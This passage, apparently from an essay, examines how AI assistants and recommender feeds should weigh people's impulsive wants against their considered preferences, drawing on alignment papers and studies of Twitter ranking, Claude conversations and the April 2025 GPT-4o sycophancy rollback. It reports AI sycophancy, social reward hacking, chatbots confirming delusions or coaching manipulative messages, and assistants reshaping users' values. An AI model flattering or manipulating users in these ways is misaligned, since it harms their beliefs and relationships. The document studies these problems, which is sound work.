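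Suppose the man's reading part expects a 30% chance that he will reach for his phone as soon as he gets home, and his scrolling part expects a 90% chance. They start with equal weights. Each time he reaches for the phone, the ratio of the scrolling part's weight to the reading part's is multiplied by $0.9/0.3 = 3$. To turn weights into hours, suppose that a part's satisfaction is the logarithm of its hours, so each extra hour is worth less to it than the one before. The best plan then divides the three hours in proportion to the weights.

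| Evenings in a row he reached for the phone | Weight on the feed | Hours for the feed | Hours for reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 75% | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 90% | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 96% | 2.89 | 0.11 |

The rule rewards accurate predictions rather than impulses. On an evening when he leaves the phone alone, the odds move back towards reading by a factor of 7, because the reading part gave that a 70% chance and the scrolling part only 10%. But people tend to be too optimistic about whether they will keep their plans, as the participants in Fedyk's experiment were when they thought they had no present bias. A planner that makes this mistake loses influence because of its optimism, which has no bearing on the value of reading.

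Kulveit and Hadshar call this kind of solution "somewhat cruel". They also worry that a part with simple values gains weight merely because it needs less of its limited thinking time to work out what it values and has more left for predicting the world.

The theorem applies to a person only if her parts hold different beliefs. In Kulveit and Hadshar's toy model, the parts share a world model, so they would all make the same predictions and their weights would never change. Psychologists would have to determine whether people's impulses and plans rest on separate predictions.

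One could instead ask the man how he wants his parts to be combined. Kulveit and Hadshar reply that the parts may also favour different rules for combining them, and that several combinations of wants and rules may each be stable. A reader who commented on the essay was less troubled by this, arguing that many of the stable outcomes are good, so people need a process they can trust rather than a single right answer. That is a reasonable reply, but it makes the choice of process very important.

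### Authority from how a commitment was made

Several writers have tried to supply such a process. Schrage, who argued that an agent serves whichever self gives the prompt, also asks who has the authority to write its standing instructions if no self is in charge of the others. His answer is "procedures, not personalities", by which he means that an instruction gets its authority from the conditions under which the person gave it. He lists reflective deliberation, explicit commitment, distance in time from temptation, and a willingness to have the decision judged by its results.

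In Schrage's example, a CFO has told an agent that manages supplier contracts to flag any renewal above a 5% threshold. At 11 p.m., the CFO tells it to push one through anyway. The agent records that the renewal exceeds the threshold and that the CFO has asked for an override, then asks the CFO to resolve the conflict. Schrage doesn't want people to be stuck with their old decisions. In his sample instructions, the CFO expressly keeps the right to reconsider and reverse them, and asks the agent to show whether a reversal is deliberate.

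Schrage's approach avoids naming a superior self, but its conditions largely determine which self has authority. At 11 p.m., the CFO is tired, has had little chance to deliberate and has no distance from the temptation to clear the queue. The conditions are close to the definition of a considered preference, so the instructions that meet them will mostly come from the reflective part. Schrage's own wording reflects this, since he describes a record of commitments that holds "a later, tempted self" to the decision of "an earlier, clearer self".

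Ranking procedures is still different from ranking wants. Schrage's conditions don't exclude any want because of what it is for. On a quiet Sunday, the woman with the coat could tell her assistant to allow one reckless purchase a month, and the coat would go through. But her impulsive part gets its way only when her reflective part has agreed in advance. Schrage could defend this by pointing out that a person who is deliberating can take her impulses into account, while a person in the grip of an impulse often forgets her plans. That is a good argument for putting the reflective self in charge, but if he makes it, he can't also claim to assume no sovereign self.

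Recording the conflict isn't neutral either. If the supplier's offer expires at midnight and the CFO goes to bed without answering, the renewal lapses. The agent has then followed the earlier instruction, although it never refused the later one.

### Norms for the assistant's role

Another way to avoid choosing between selves is to start from the assistant's job. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that anyone can combine a person's changing preferences into a single target. A developer who treated the person as a series of time-slices and added up what each one wants would have to decide how much weight to give past, present and future slices, and would be ignoring whatever makes them one person. Using her informed preferences helps if she changes her mind because she has learned something, but it helps less if her values drift or she decides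 to care about something new, because her later preferences are then no better informed than her earlier ones.

They propose that an AI should follow standards appropriate to its role, much as a good nurse does without a theory of each patient's true self. In their view, developers who train chatbots on human ratings already do something like this. The raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it, so the system learns a standard for answers rather than any one person's preferences.

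Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest holding a general-purpose AI assistant to the standard of a good human assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user values. When the user has to choose between options that are hard to compare, it helps them understand the options and stays agnostic about which is best. It lets the user's values change without manipulating those values, and it respects other people. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate the exact standards, so that each of them could accept the result.

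In the coat example, a negotiated norm might require a banking assistant to remind a customer of her limit once, then lift it if she asks again. The assistant could follow that norm without deciding which of her two instructions expressed her real self. But whoever negotiates the norm still has to choose between her selves when deciding how much a late request should count.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards the planner in their suggestions. They say that a person's values "can take priority over their immediate requests and preferences". If a user wants to harm someone out of anger, they say, the assistant might dissuade him from acting against his "better nature". That would be good for the football father, but anyone who calls one part of him his better nature has already ranked it above the others.

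The negotiation of standards may also favour the reflective part of the self. People draw up standards in meetings and consultations, usually by day and with time to think. Nobody consults a woman at 11:30 at night while she has a coat in her shopping basket. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour standards that no stakeholder could reasonably reject, but their stakeholders are whole people, so a person's impulsive part has no separate right to object.

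Public norms have an advantage over a ranking inside one company's software, because customers and regulators can read and argue about them. But public norms are less personal, so one designed for people who often regret late-night purchases would annoy someone who thinks most clearly at midnight.

### Governing how preferences change

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran shift attention from what a person wants to how an AI changes it. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, the long-term commitments that make up a person's identity, and abstract values. All of these change over time, and interaction with AI is one of the things that change them. Kanwal and Tran would therefore let an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, within five constraints:

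- the layers of her preferences should not conflict too much;
- she should endorse the course of events when she looks back on it;
- the system should not shift her preferences too far or too fast;
- it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate;
- when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The constraint on conflict between layers has the form

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_t \le \varepsilon$$

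Here $D_t$ measures how strongly her layers disagree at time $t$, the factor $\gamma$ can reduce the weight of conflict in the distant future, and $\varepsilon$ is the total conflict that the designer will tolerate. Some of the measures that Kanwal and Tran suggest for $D_t$ are symmetric. Suppose the short-term wants of the man with three free hours favour reading tonight with a probability of 10%, and his values favour it with a probability of 90%. The disagreement disappears if his wants move to 90% or if his values move to 10%. If this were the only constraint, an assistant could satisfy it by making him stop caring about books, much as the productivity assistant made its user stop caring about friends.

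Kanwal and Tran clearly don't want that. When someone's job undermines the family it was meant to support, they would have the person revise the practical goal to fit the higher commitment. Their explanation therefore includes a preference for higher layers that the formula lacks, so an engineer who implemented only the formula would leave it out.

For the second constraint, which concerns how a person looks back, Kanwal and Tran judge a course of events by the preferences she has at the end, $\theta_T$, so her last self has a veto that her earlier selves lack. The choice of $T$ can change the verdict. A student whose assistant made him practise the violin every day might resent it after one year and be grateful after ten. They use a fixed end date for simplicity and mention alternatives, such as requiring endorsement over a longer period.

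The AI may also have shaped the later self who judges the outcome, so the man who no longer cares about his friends may look back with satisfaction. The limit on influence should guard against this by comparing his preferences with those he would have developed under some baseline, such as minimal intervention, and capping the difference at each step and in total. But the cap applies equally to changes for the better, so it would restrict an assistant that helped the gambler lose his craving as much as one that fed it.

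Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for addiction, and that designers must also judge which changes count as improvements. They don't claim that the five constraints are the only correct ones, but they want designers to state their judgements openly so that others can examine them. The framework therefore still involves a ranking, though one that is harder to hide.

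### Dilemmas within a relationship

The influence that Kanwal and Tran want to limit may be strongest when someone comes to see an AI as a friend or partner. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) use *socioaffective alignment* to mean alignment that takes account of how an AI and its user influence each other socially and emotionally. They warn of *social reward hacking*, in which an AI uses social cues, such as flattery, to get longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term psychological well-being. This can happen even if neither the developer nor the user intends it.

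Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas within a person. An AI companion can give him what he wants now or challenge him for his long-term benefit. It can help him make decisions, but the more it shapes his preferences, the less clear it is that the decisions are his own. It can relieve his loneliness, but it may also draw him away from other people. The researchers connect these dilemmas to the psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (a sense of belonging and connection to others).

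Needs offer a standard that doesn't belong to any one part of a person, but they can conflict. Suppose a widower talks to an AI companion every evening and has stopped going to choir practice. If the companion keeps urging him to go back, it may serve his need for relatedness but reduce his autonomy somewhat. A list of needs doesn't settle how much of one is worth giving up for another.

Kirk and colleagues mostly leave the dilemmas open. They suggest that an AI could deliberately make some kinds of help harder to get, so that users keep their own skills. They also suggest that it could use rational persuasion to help people change, "if this is sought by the user". That condition protects the widower from being pushed to change when he doesn't want to. But if he asks for encouragement in the morning and in the evening tells the companion to drop the subject, the companion still has to choose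 which request to follow.

### Asking both sides for reasons

Lang would have the widower and the AI talk it through. He developed his co-reasoning model to deal with the anchoring problem, and it gives an adviser more authority than a flatterer but less than someone who decides for the user. If the AI doubts what the widower says about himself, it has to explain why, and he has to explain why he thinks he has changed. Both start by assuming that someone who held a value yesterday still holds it today unless something has happened. The more sudden, important and unexplained the change, the more explanation the AI may ask for.

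The user only has to show that he really holds his new value, not that the value is right. The widower could say that the choir reminds him of his wife and that he would rather spend his evenings differently now. The adviser never forbids him to do anything. If the conversation doesn't settle whether his values have changed, it leaves its model of him as it is until it learns more.

Lang is open about his main ranking, in which the adviser supports the dominant outlook by default. The demand for reasons creates a less obvious ranking, because it favours whichever part of a person is better at giving them. In Huck Finn's case, that was the part that favoured reporting Jim. Lang recognises the problem. He cites Huck as someone whose unendorsed outlook may have been the better one, and says that signs of a weak will are never conclusive. But the adviser keeps advising from the old model while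 it waits for an explanation.

The demand for reasons also fits awkwardly with Lang's account of these conflicts. Following Callard, he thinks that deliberation can't resolve the deepest ones, so the person has to decide without it. In such a case, the widower may have no further reason to give, and an adviser that kept asking for one would hold him to his old outlook because he couldn't answer. The adviser should sometimes accept "I've decided," particularly when a mistake would do him little harm.

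The adviser also risks changing the user to fit its model of him. People tend to trust machines too readily, and Lang accepts that a user may believe a false claim about his own values until it becomes true. If the adviser tells the widower often enough that he is a sociable man hiding from his grief, he may come to agree, and neither of them will be able to tell whether the adviser discovered this or caused it.

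### A rule with no favourites

A rule can avoid giving any moment of a person's life priority over another. *Constructive Alignment* describes work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, who first show how existing methods favour particular moments. These methods include feeds, training on human ratings, and learning by imitating people, which favours the preferences people had when they gave the demonstrations. Carroll and colleagues then consider a rule that lets an AI act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always passes this test, so Kanwal and Tran expect that an AI following the rule would often do nothing.

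Doing nothing also favours one of the parts. At breakfast the woman prefers keeping the limit to lifting it, so under this rule the limit stays and she doesn't get the coat. But suppose she had ordered the coat the night before and asks the assistant at breakfast to cancel it. At night she prefers keeping the order to cancelling it, so the order stands and the coat arrives. Her preferences are the same in both cases, so the rule favours whichever part acted first.

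## What feeds and chatbots show about serving momentary wants

The woman with the coat, the gambler and the widower are fictional, so their cases can't show how AI systems affect real people. Two claims need evidence: that the records AI systems learn from favour momentary wants over considered preferences, and that people end up worse off when a system serves those wants. A study can support one claim without the other. For example, people might click on more gossip than they would like without being worse off.

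### What Twitter's ranking selected

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the tweets that Twitter (now X) chose for people with the tweets they said they wanted. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or staying on it for at least two minutes.

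The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged the emotions it expressed, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

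Milli and colleagues report differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings spread. The last column below converts these into the approximate chance that a random tweet from the ranked feed would score higher than a random one from the chronological feed. The conversion assumes that ratings follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true because participants had few answers to choose from.

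| What participants rated | Difference, ranked minus chronological | Chance that the ranked tweet scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 | 63% |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 | 58% |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 | 57% |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 | 53% |
| Wanting to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 | 52% |
| Wanting to see tweets like it, political tweets only | −0.18 | 45% |

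Twitter's ranking algorithm made the feed noticeably angrier but hardly changed how much people wanted the tweets they saw. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so they were spending more time there without liking the tweets much more. But participants did rate the ranked tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, which doesn't fit the idea that engagement ranking generally works against what people say they want. The results for political tweets fit that idea better. A chronological feed is also easy to improve on, since its tweets aren't chosen for what anyone would like.

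Milli and colleagues then built each person a third feed from the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of the same pool of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, mostly because it dropped tweets by people on the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about as common. When people say what they want, they may therefore ask for a feed that is friendlier but also more one-sided. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side is partly deliberate. An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found the opposite for race and religion, where engagement ranking favoured the user's own group and stated preferences reduced the effect.

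The ratings are an imperfect measure of considered preferences because participants gave them while reading, before they could tell whether a tweet had been worth their attention. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. And the algorithm had already shaped the chronological feed, since people often follow accounts it has shown them.

A moment of anger doesn't necessarily last, either. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Guess and colleagues that measured the effect of Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms over periods of up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between political camps. But the study couldn't capture how ranking changes what people write.

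A more recent experiment suggests that people can enjoy a platform with fewer toxic posts. Northwestern University (2026) describes a comparison of a chronological feed, an engagement feed modelled on those of X and Meta, and a "diversified" feed that gave less prominence to extremely active users and toxic posts and more to constructive ones. The researchers analysed roughly 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic content without reducing people's enjoyment of the platform. Since it changed several things at once, the result doesn't show which of them mattered. People can also enjoy a platform without thinking that their time on it was well spent.

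### Thumbs-up for conversations that may mislead

Chatbots collect approval more directly than feeds do, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people use these buttons to reward conversations that could harm them. The study covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

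Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so they mainly measured the *potential* for each of these:

- *reality distortion*, where the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, as when Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot;
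- *value judgement distortion*, where the user hands moral judgements to Claude, for example by asking whether she is a good person;
- *action distortion*, where the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values.

Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each scale. When it rated the potential for harm as moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user saying she regretted following Claude's advice. Finally, the system grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

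More than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their figures as precise rates.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

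Sharma and colleagues also analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average, across topics and for all three kinds of distortion. Training a chatbot directly on these ratings could therefore reward the behaviour.

The higher approval rate for flagged conversations doesn't show that users approved on impulse. In many of those conversations, Claude gave the user just what she asked for, such as a verdict on her boyfriend, while the average rate includes conversations in which it failed. Suppose users approve of 80% of conversations in which the chatbot does what they asked and 20% of those in which it doesn't. If it fails in 25% of ordinary conversations but only 5% of flagged ones, users will approve of 65% of ordinary conversations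 and 77% of flagged ones, even if none of them likes being misled.

Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have a robust desire to defer to someone else. A woman who hates writing difficult messages might decide, after thinking it over, that Claude should write hers, and her thumbs-up would express a considered preference. The ratings can't show whether users have such a preference, because they apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

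In one group of about 50 conversations, users sent partners, exes and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and later expressed regret, writing things like "it wasn't me". Conversations that showed this kind of distorted action got far fewer thumbs-up than average. Regret comes later than approval and with more information, so it is probably closer to a considered preference, but it doesn't prove harm. A man may regret an honest message to his brother because it started a row, even if they get on better a year later.

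People can also be harmed without regretting it. Most users who visibly adopted a false belief kept believing it, some even after ending relationships or losing money. Their conversations received more approval than average.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the kind of reward model that developers use in training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 32 answers to each. They then used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to select the highest-scoring ones. Selecting more strictly did not much change the share of disempowering answers.

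A signal built with some care needn't share the bias of raw thumbs-up data. That weakens the claim that chatbots favour impulse by default, although a reward model that neither rewards nor penalises serving impulse won't correct the problem either. The AI grader was inconsistent, and Sharma and colleagues say the true effect may be smaller than they measured.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

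In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI had added thumbs-up data from users to the training, and the updated model was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

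ChatGPT learns from several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

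User approval misled OpenAI a second time when it tested the finished model. A small group of users tried the update, and their ratings and behaviour suggested they liked it. OpenAI's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

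This is strong evidence that immediate approval can mislead a developer, because the developer had good reason to prefer another explanation. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal caused the problem, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed, and it published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal.

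The episode also counts against the idea that sycophancy is unavoidable. Earlier versions also learned from human judgements, and OpenAI says its main training signal limited sycophancy until the company weakened that signal's influence. OpenAI itself judged the update bad, and it published no follow-up showing that the users who had liked it changed their minds.

### Time that people had planned to spend differently

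Ratings and clicks show what people approve of or do, but not whether they would have chosen it in advance. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested this with a 2020 experiment on phone use. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these at the start.

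The experiment gave some participants, chosen at random, a commitment device that let them set daily time limits for each app. They weren't paid to set limits. Any change to a limit took effect only the next day, so they usually couldn't cancel it when it began to annoy them. Over twelve weeks, having this option reduced their use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, compared with people who lacked it. Among those with the option, 78% still had limits strict enough to matter in the last three weeks. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

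Allcott and colleagues also offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes less per day, a 39% drop. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes less per day over the first three weeks and 12 minutes less over the next three, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit.

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the use of these apps, or about 48 minutes a day. This is larger than the 16% they measured because their model adds the effect of habit, in which giving in today makes the apps more tempting tomorrow. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price. *Digital addiction*, a 2026 Brookings policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, puts the share at about a third, but it draws on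 the same 2020 experiment, so it isn't a replication.

The experiment supports the claim that people overuse these apps by their own standards, but the researchers estimate that poor self-control accounts for less than a third of the time spent on them. At the start, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount. The participants had also chosen to join a study of their phone use, most had more free time than usual because of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, all of which may have affected the results.

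People also predicted their own use fairly accurately. The comparison group underestimated its future use of the apps by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user who expects to enjoy a visit and ends up at −4 makes a much worse mistake, so the typical participant was probably closer to the user who knows her weakness and opens the app anyway.

The evidence that the extra time made people worse off is weaker. Both the limits and the payments reduced signs of addiction, such as losing sleep to phone use. The payments also improved people's reported concentration, but produced no statistically significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. People spent about half of the time the limits saved on other apps on the same phone.

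The experiment changed people's limits and incentives but not the apps, so it can't show how much of the problem the ranking algorithms cause. Participants also wanted to restrict their use of web browsers, which have no feed.

### Wanting, liking and feeling better off

Psychologists distinguish *wanting* something, the pull towards it, from *liking* it, the pleasure of having it. The two usually go together, but someone can keep eating crisps long after the crisps have stopped tasting good. If feeds worked the same way, serving momentary wants would be hard to defend, because people wouldn't even enjoy what they saw.

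Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, ran an experiment that distinguishes wanting and liking from feeling better off. They first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each of a set of news articles. They then used the answers to train one model to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

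In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated 42 articles. The researchers then recommended one of ten further articles to each person, choosing the one the person would actually want most, the one they would ideally want most, or one at random. A typical recommendation based on ideal wants was an article of personal finance tips, while a typical one based on actual wants was about a paternity scandal.

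Participants could accept the recommendation or take an article picked at random from a set of ten. Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen, so the reactions didn't come only from people who had accepted it. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed. The scores below are on a seven-point scale, except in the first and last rows.

| Measure | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article |
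|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay for the service each month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People both wanted and liked the actual-preference article more, so the bag of crisps is the wrong comparison for this experiment. Readers enjoyed the scandal but said it had done them less good. Someone who thinks pleasure counts can reasonably say the momentary want was worth serving, while someone who gives more weight to whether people feel better off will prefer the finance tips. The experiment measured both outcomes, but it can't determine how much each should count.

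The benefit of the ideal recommendation also depends on people reading it. Participants in the experiment had to, but 60% of those who received it would have preferred a random article. Suppose that on a real website only willing people read the recommended article, that they react to it like everyone else, and that the bottom of the seven-point scale means no benefit. Of every 100 people, 52 would then gain 2.2 points each from the actual recommendation, for a total of 114, and 40 would gain 2.9 points each from the ideal one, for a total of 116. The ideal recommendation would therefore lose nearly all of its advantage. A website might recover some of it over time, since people said they were a little more likely to return to a service that recommended by ideal preferences.

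The two models would have recommended the same article to about half of the people in the training study, even though the researchers had picked the ten articles partly because they provoked disagreement between actual and ideal preferences. A system that learned only from actual preferences would also have served those people's ideals, at least on that occasion.

Each participant read one article for a couple of minutes and answered immediately, so "better off" records how people felt, not whether their lives changed. Khambatta and colleagues also relied on people's reports of what they actually wanted, which can differ from what they click on. Answers about what people would ideally read may partly reflect a wish to look serious, a problem for any attempt to measure ideal preferences.

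### Advice and companionship

Wanting and liking are harder to separate when the product is a relationship. Kirk and colleagues describe a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot, talked to it for hours without a break, and felt addicted, but also enjoyed its company more than that of "99% of people". They add that people spend about four times as long in conversations on Character.AI, a platform for AI companions, as with ChatGPT. That figure alone doesn't establish whether people like the companions more or find them harder to leave. Some users describe relief from loneliness, and others describe dependence.

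In a 2025 randomised trial, Hannah Kirk and colleagues studied AI that seeks a relationship with its user, treating wanting and liking as separate outcomes. In another randomised trial that year, Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily followed an AI's personal advice but that their well-being did not improve. Sharma and colleagues summarise both trials as finding no discernible long-term benefit to psychological health or well-being.

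These null results count against both sides. People who defend AI companions and advice by pointing to how much users want them would expect some lasting benefit, and the trials didn't detect one. But failing to detect a benefit isn't the same as finding harm. Someone can enjoy a month of conversations, as she might enjoy a month of television, and be no happier at the end.

Experiments on sycophantic advice come closer to showing damage. Sharma and colleagues report that in a study by Cheng and colleagues (2025), people in real conflicts with someone they knew became less willing to repair the relationship after interacting with a sycophantic AI. If a man tells a chatbot about a quarrel with his sister and it assures him that he was right, he gets the reassurance he wanted but may not apologize to her. Some of the harm then falls on her, and his rating of the chatbot wouldn't measure that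 harm, however carefully he reflected.

Being unwilling to make peace isn't always a mistake, though. If his sister has been stealing from him, keeping his distance could be wise. Calling the effect a harm assumes that most people in such experiments would have done better to make up, or at least that an AI which agrees with everyone is a poor guide to who should.

### From feeds and chats to agents

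None of this evidence is directly about an assistant that has someone's credit card. People mainly lose time to feeds, whereas an agent can do its damage in a single act. A finding that people spend 48 minutes a day too long on their phones is weak evidence of how often they would tell an agent to do something they'd regret.

The closest evidence comes from conversations in which people asked Claude to script their private lives. In one group, users returned dozens of times for the exact words of romantic messages, down to the emojis, and appeared to send them with few changes. They still had to copy the text and press send. An agent with access to the messages could do that for them, which would remove one of the last chances to reconsider. But Claude sometimes told users to wait three or four hours before replying, so handing a message to an AI doesn't always make it go out faster. The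 delay was tactical, since the same conversations included advice on manipulating the other person, and an agent could wait those hours without the user reconsidering the message.

In the December sample, roughly 1 in 5,600 conversations (0.018%) showed signs that a user had acted against her own values on Claude's advice. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably lower bounds, because a person who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. An agent's records would also show every message it sent, but they could easily contain just as little evidence of regret.

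The studies also provide little evidence on whether the harm grows as systems become more capable, because none of them compares weaker and stronger systems with the same users. Sharma and colleagues did find that moderate and severe potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise continued over several months, whereas a change of model alone would have produced a sudden jump. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. Better models may also have caused the trend without causing more harm. If Claude made fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people would have rated a conversation to complain about one, and personal conversations would have become a larger share of the ratings even if they were no more common than before.

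## Whether impulsive and considered preferences can be told apart

Clicks, purchases and thumbs-up ratings seldom show whether someone acted on an impulse or on a considered preference. To separate the two, a researcher needs more varied data or assumptions about how people choose, and usually both.

### One choice with two explanations

Suppose a man takes 6 units of satisfaction today instead of 10 tomorrow. He may have present bias, with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$ in the economists' formula, so that tomorrow's 10 is worth only 5 to him now. Or he may be consistently impatient, with $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.55$, so that tomorrow's 10 is worth 5.5. He takes the 6 in both cases, so economists face what they call an identification problem, because the choice alone can't show which description is right.

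Offering him the same rewards a day ahead gives different results.

| Choice | Present bias ($\beta = 0.5$, $\delta = 1$) | Consistent impatience ($\beta = 1$, $\delta = 0.55$) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 today or 10 tomorrow | 6 against 5: takes the 6 | 6 against 5.5: takes the 6 |
| 6 tomorrow or 10 the day after | 3 against 5: takes the 10 | 3.3 against 3.03: takes the 6 |

A person with present bias plans to wait for a larger, later reward and then changes his mind, whereas a consistently impatient person wants the smaller, earlier reward whenever he is asked. An assistant that made the consistently impatient person wait would be holding him to a preference he has never expressed.

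A reversal shows that his choices conflict, but not which one should prevail. The same choices could arise because temptation distorts his judgement on the day, or because he judges badly from a distance, forgetting how good the 6 will feel.

The test also assumes that the observer knows what the rewards are worth to the person choosing and that only the delay matters. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two diners, Nate and Kate, who both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. Each has a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the mediocre restaurant because she would rather be safe. Someone who saw only Kate's bookings might wrongly conclude that she likes the mediocre restaurant more.

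### Why more observation doesn't settle it

It would be natural to hope that enough data would remove these ambiguities. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it wouldn't. They divide a person into a *reward function* $R$, which scores how good each action is for her in each situation, and a *planner* $p$, which turns those scores into behaviour and contains all her biases. Her *policy* $\pi$ is what she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function are a possible explanation of her if

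$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows a person's policy $\pi$ perfectly, so watching her for longer would add nothing. They show that any reward function is still compatible with her behaviour, because for every reward function there is a planner that produces $\pi$ from it.

The woman with the coat, who sets a limit at breakfast and lifts it at night, fits at least five explanations.

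| What she wants | How she turns it into action |
|---|---|
| The flat more than the coat | Well in the morning, impulsively at night |
| The coat more than the flat | Well at night, too anxiously in the morning |
| To do exactly what she does at each hour | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly what she does at each hour | By always picking the worst option |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores her wants |

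When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the explanation. By that measure, some of the absurd explanations do best. Once a program contains the woman's behaviour, it takes very little extra code to add that she wants to do whatever she does. A realistic account has to describe her goals and her biases separately, which takes more code. It also takes little code to reverse all her goals and have the planner act against the goals it is given, which produces the same behaviour, so simplicity can't even distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

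A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue only that their result holds for "reasonable" languages, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that observation can't supply. A developer might assume that people pursue their goals better when they are rested, or that they usually mean what they say about their goals. The second assumption is necessary even if the woman says she regrets the coat, because speaking is also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is acting irrationally, so they must already share assumptions of this kind. It may therefore be possible to tell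 impulses from considered preferences, but a company that claims to have learned the difference from data alone has left out the assumptions it relied on.

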